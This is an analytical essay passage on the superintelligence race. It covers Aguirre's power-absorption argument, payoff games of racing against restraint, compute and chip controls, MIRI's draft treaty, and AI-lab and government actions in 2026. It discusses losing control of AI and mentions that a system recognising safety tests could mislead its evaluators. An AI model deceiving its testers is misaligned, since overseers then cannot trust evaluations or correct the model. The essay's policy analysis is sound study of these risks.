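Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that a superintelligence would absorb power instead of granting it, so the winner of a race to build one might gain nothing. Governments race because they think intelligence is power and expect to hold it. Aguirre compares the owner of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if the bylaws required everyone to do what the fern wanted, it couldn't understand or direct the business.

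He sees only four ways for a race to end. An agreement or an outside force might stop it. The competitors might destroy one another's ability to continue. One side might win, but only by stopping all the others from building their own systems, and nuclear-armed rivals who saw this coming would try to steal or destroy its work. Or several sides might reach superintelligence at about the same time. If they lost control, the AI would have won, and if they somehow kept it, hostile governments would each have an extraordinarily powerful weapon.

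If Aguirre is right, a lone racer in the two-country game would not get the 10 it hopes to win. If winning is worth no more than the 5 that each country gets from joint restraint, a country gains nothing by racing against a restrained rival, however small the risk of disaster. This point is separate from the danger of extinction, because a kind superintelligence might leave everyone healthy but give the government that built it no more influence than any other.

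Aguirre thinks governments can learn this. Near the end of the Cold War, he says, American and Soviet leaders realised that even an unanswered nuclear attack would cause a nuclear winter that would ruin the attacker, and major arms agreements followed. Today's leaders would have to reach a similar conclusion about a technology nobody has seen in use.

But a country can gain real power from AI systems it still controls, such as ones that find weaknesses in a rival's software. Katzke and Futerman similarly say that the United States can keep a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. Aguirre's argument gives a country a reason to stop before its systems become uncontrollable, but nobody knows exactly when that will happen. A government slightly behind its rival will therefore be tempted to go slightly further.

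### Whose estimate decides?

The game treats each country as a single player, but its leaders may have different interests from its citizens. Suppose a leader expects so much wealth or glory that winning is worth 50 to him instead of 10. He will race against a restrained rival at any risk below 30%, while his citizens would want him to race only if the risk were below 4.5%.

Leaders may also fear defeat more than the original game assumes. At a 10% risk, a country in that game should hold back if its rival is at least 43% likely to do the same. A leader who thinks defeat is as bad as extinction would have to be at least 94% sure that the rival will hold back. By contrast, Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought it better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity when scientists considered whether the first atomic test might burn up the atmosphere.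 A leader whose power depends on winning may find that choice harder to accept than most of the people he governs.

Trust can also break down because governments disagree about *q*. Suppose one puts it at 2% and the other at 20%. The first will race whatever happens. The second would prefer joint restraint, but if it sees its rival racing, it does better by racing too (−20 instead of −24). Both are rational, and they race because they interpret the evidence differently. Katzke and Futerman suggest that countries could establish trust by showing each other that they are rational, but that would not settle this disagreement.

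The problem gets worse as the number of builders grows. In a simple example, ten laboratories will each build only if they estimate the risk at less than 4.5%. The true risk is 10%, but each laboratory independently has a one-in-ten chance of estimating it that low. The chance that at least one of them builds is 65%, and with twenty laboratories it is 88%. In what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse, the most optimistic builder decides for everybody and is also the one most likely to have underestimated the risk.

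These figures assume that the laboratories make their mistakes independently, but real laboratories read much of the same research and so may make the same mistakes. A careful laboratory could also ask why no other had gone ahead, and raise its estimate of the risk. But one that thinks it understands the problem better than its rivals may just conclude that they are too cautious.

### Controllable tools

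Aguirre wants people to build powerful tools instead of successors. He thinks the greatest danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. A program that designs drugs better than any chemist but can do nothing else isn't general, and an assistant that needs a person's approval for each step isn't autonomous. He expects such tools to provide much of what people want from AI, including new medicines and faster science.

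To prevent the dangerous combination, governments would limit how much computation developers could use to train a system and how fast the system could run. Manufacturers could build the limits into the chips. For example, a chip might need its licence renewed regularly, so that the authorities could switch a system off by withholding the renewal. A chip could also prove roughly where it was by answering a signal quickly, because the answer can't travel faster than light. Developers who still combined all three properties would have to pay for any harm their systems caused, even if they had taken care.

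Good tools would make restraint more attractive. If they raised the value of joint restraint in the game from 5 to 8, racing alone would be worthwhile only at risks below 1.8%. The weak point is that people can connect tools to one another. A drug-design program, a general assistant and software that automatically approves every step might together have all the properties that Aguirre wants to keep apart.

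He doesn't rule out eventually building successors that are more like wise benefactors than tools, but he wants humanity as a whole to make that decision after it has learned how to build them safely.

### A conditional ban

The Superintelligence Statement of October 2025 also leaves the possibility open, because its prohibition could be lifted with broad scientific agreement and strong public support. The first condition would take the decision away from the most optimistic builder, and the second would take it away from leaders with an unusual amount to gain. Bess demands complete certainty, which is stricter than the statement's conditions.

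The Statement requires scientists to agree that the work is controllable. Someone like Faggella, who hopes for a worthy successor that nobody controls, could never meet that requirement, however strong the evidence that the successor would be conscious and kind.

The Statement doesn't explain how anyone would enforce a prohibition. The MIRI researchers try to explain this in their draft agreement, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition and pressure other countries to join. Developers could not use more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetical operations to train a model. They would need approval and monitoring to train models using between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and could train smaller models freely. The upper limit is low, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. People could keep using existing models.

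Inspectors would have to know where the chips were. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, an Nvidia AI chip, would have to keep their chips in a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover many universities and small companies.

The agreement would also ban some research, which the MIRI researchers say they regret. Better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train today would take 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years, and developers could train it without approval. Governments would eventually have to monitor home computers or give up enforcing the limit. The researchers estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research, so they think governments could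 check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

Governments would first respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions, and might then disrupt the project by other means. They could lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had several years of success and agreed on which methods worked. The MIRI researchers think this could take decades. They would also want strong protection against misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build superintelligence.

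### Should safety research stop too?

Someone who accepts the argument from uncontrollability might go further and oppose research on controlling successors, because it could encourage people to build them. The game shows how this could happen. Suppose the risk is 10% and both countries are holding back, so each gets 5. Then researchers reduce the risk to 4%. Racing now looks better whatever the rival does, so both countries race and each gets −4, which leaves people worse off even though the technology is safer.

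If the countries are already racing, the same research raises their payoff from −10 to −4. This case is much closer to the present situation, since companies are still competing to build more capable systems. Stopping safety research would also make a conditional ban permanent, because nobody could ever show that building had become safe. Researchers could reduce the danger of encouraging a race by prioritizing inspection methods, which make restraint easier to trust without making racing more attractive.

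### Objections to a ban

The MIRI researchers concede that their agreement would prevent valuable uses of AI, hurt industry and financial markets, and end the United States' technological lead. They think even a 10% chance of extinction justifies accepting these losses. Critics who care most about people alive now may disagree. On Bostrom's figures, a delay could lead to many deaths, and a person who wanted to live as many years as possible would accept a risk well above 10%.

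A ban might also strengthen authoritarian governments. To enforce it, states would track chips, monitor training and watch researchers, and officials could misuse these powers. The MIRI researchers reply that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence. But if nobody could control it, it wouldn't give those people lasting power, and the reply would have to rest on the power they could gain from weaker systems.

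Enforcing a ban could itself lead to war. Yudkowsky has written that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Katzke and Futerman hope that the prospect of conflict would deter cheating once leaders understood the danger. That is plausible for leaders who expect disaster, but a leader who thinks the risk of disaster is 2% may see the ban as a trick to keep his country weak, and the strike as an ordinary attack.

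A secret project is another worry. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that leaders might one day have to choose between trusting the agreement and abandoning it to build a superintelligence themselves. Countries would keep their chips under the agreement, so a country that broke it might make quick progress toward superintelligence. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might give everyone else a decade or more to respond, but countries would then lose the AI services they already use.

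### What companies and governments did in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. The statement doesn't ask for an immediate slowdown. It describes every company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

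In a 12 September essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slower pace. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed the idea within nine hours. But any of them could have slowed down without the others. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, listed reasons they hadn't, including competition with one another, planned share sales and a White House that didn't want to lose its lead over China. On 29 September the companies signed an accord at the White House, promising to police themselves. The accord is voluntary, so it gives little assurance to a company that doubts its rivals.

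Anthropic went further on 30 November, delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reported. It also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the field before using it to help make later models more capable. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research is continuing and that dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' abilities to work such as security and monitoring.

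On the same day, Amodei set out what he wanted Congress to require of every company. His proposals include risk assessments, independent audits, outside evaluators working inside the laboratories, government power to block training or releases, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a copy of an Axios article, quotes him: "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". The wait he wants for everyone is at least four times as long as the one Anthropic has accepted alone. A company in a trust dilemma would behave this way, holding back a little by itself and much more if its rivals must do the same.

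OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, warned that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". They proposed a limit on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence, and developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Aguirre's view is close to this, but he wants governments to keep companies from building superintelligence at all until people know how to do it safely, while OpenAI's plan would let companies approach it in stages. The plan depends on tests that show when a system is about to become uncontrollable, and a system that recognised the tests could mislead the people running them.

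Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, supported a proposal by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact under which humans must always control AI. Taken literally, that principle would forbid any successor that its makers couldn't control, whatever its values.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the firms they are supposed to restrain. He said large laboratories could afford the fixed costs but the makers of small custom models couldn't. Anthropic has an interest in such rules, and it had sold shares to the public eleven days earlier. But the danger is the same whatever Amodei's motives, and Congress could exempt most small developers by applying the rules only above a threshold of computing power. The rules then wouldn't cover small models, which safety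 campaigners have long warned that people can download and customise in ways that leave few safeguards.

By early December Congress had passed no new law. Representative Yassamin Ansari had called for a ban on superintelligence, but President Trump opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported. The "SI" in that title stands for "super intelligence", Trump's name for all AI.

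The United States and China had begun to talk, which AI Frontiers had recommended in 2025 as a starting point. In September they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. In the statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments promise only to exchange views. The channel could still stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack.

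Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. China's official news agency reported that Xi had spoken more broadly of keeping AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The agreement Bessent described doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks, and it covers only military use of AI, so it doesn't limit how capable a system either country may build.
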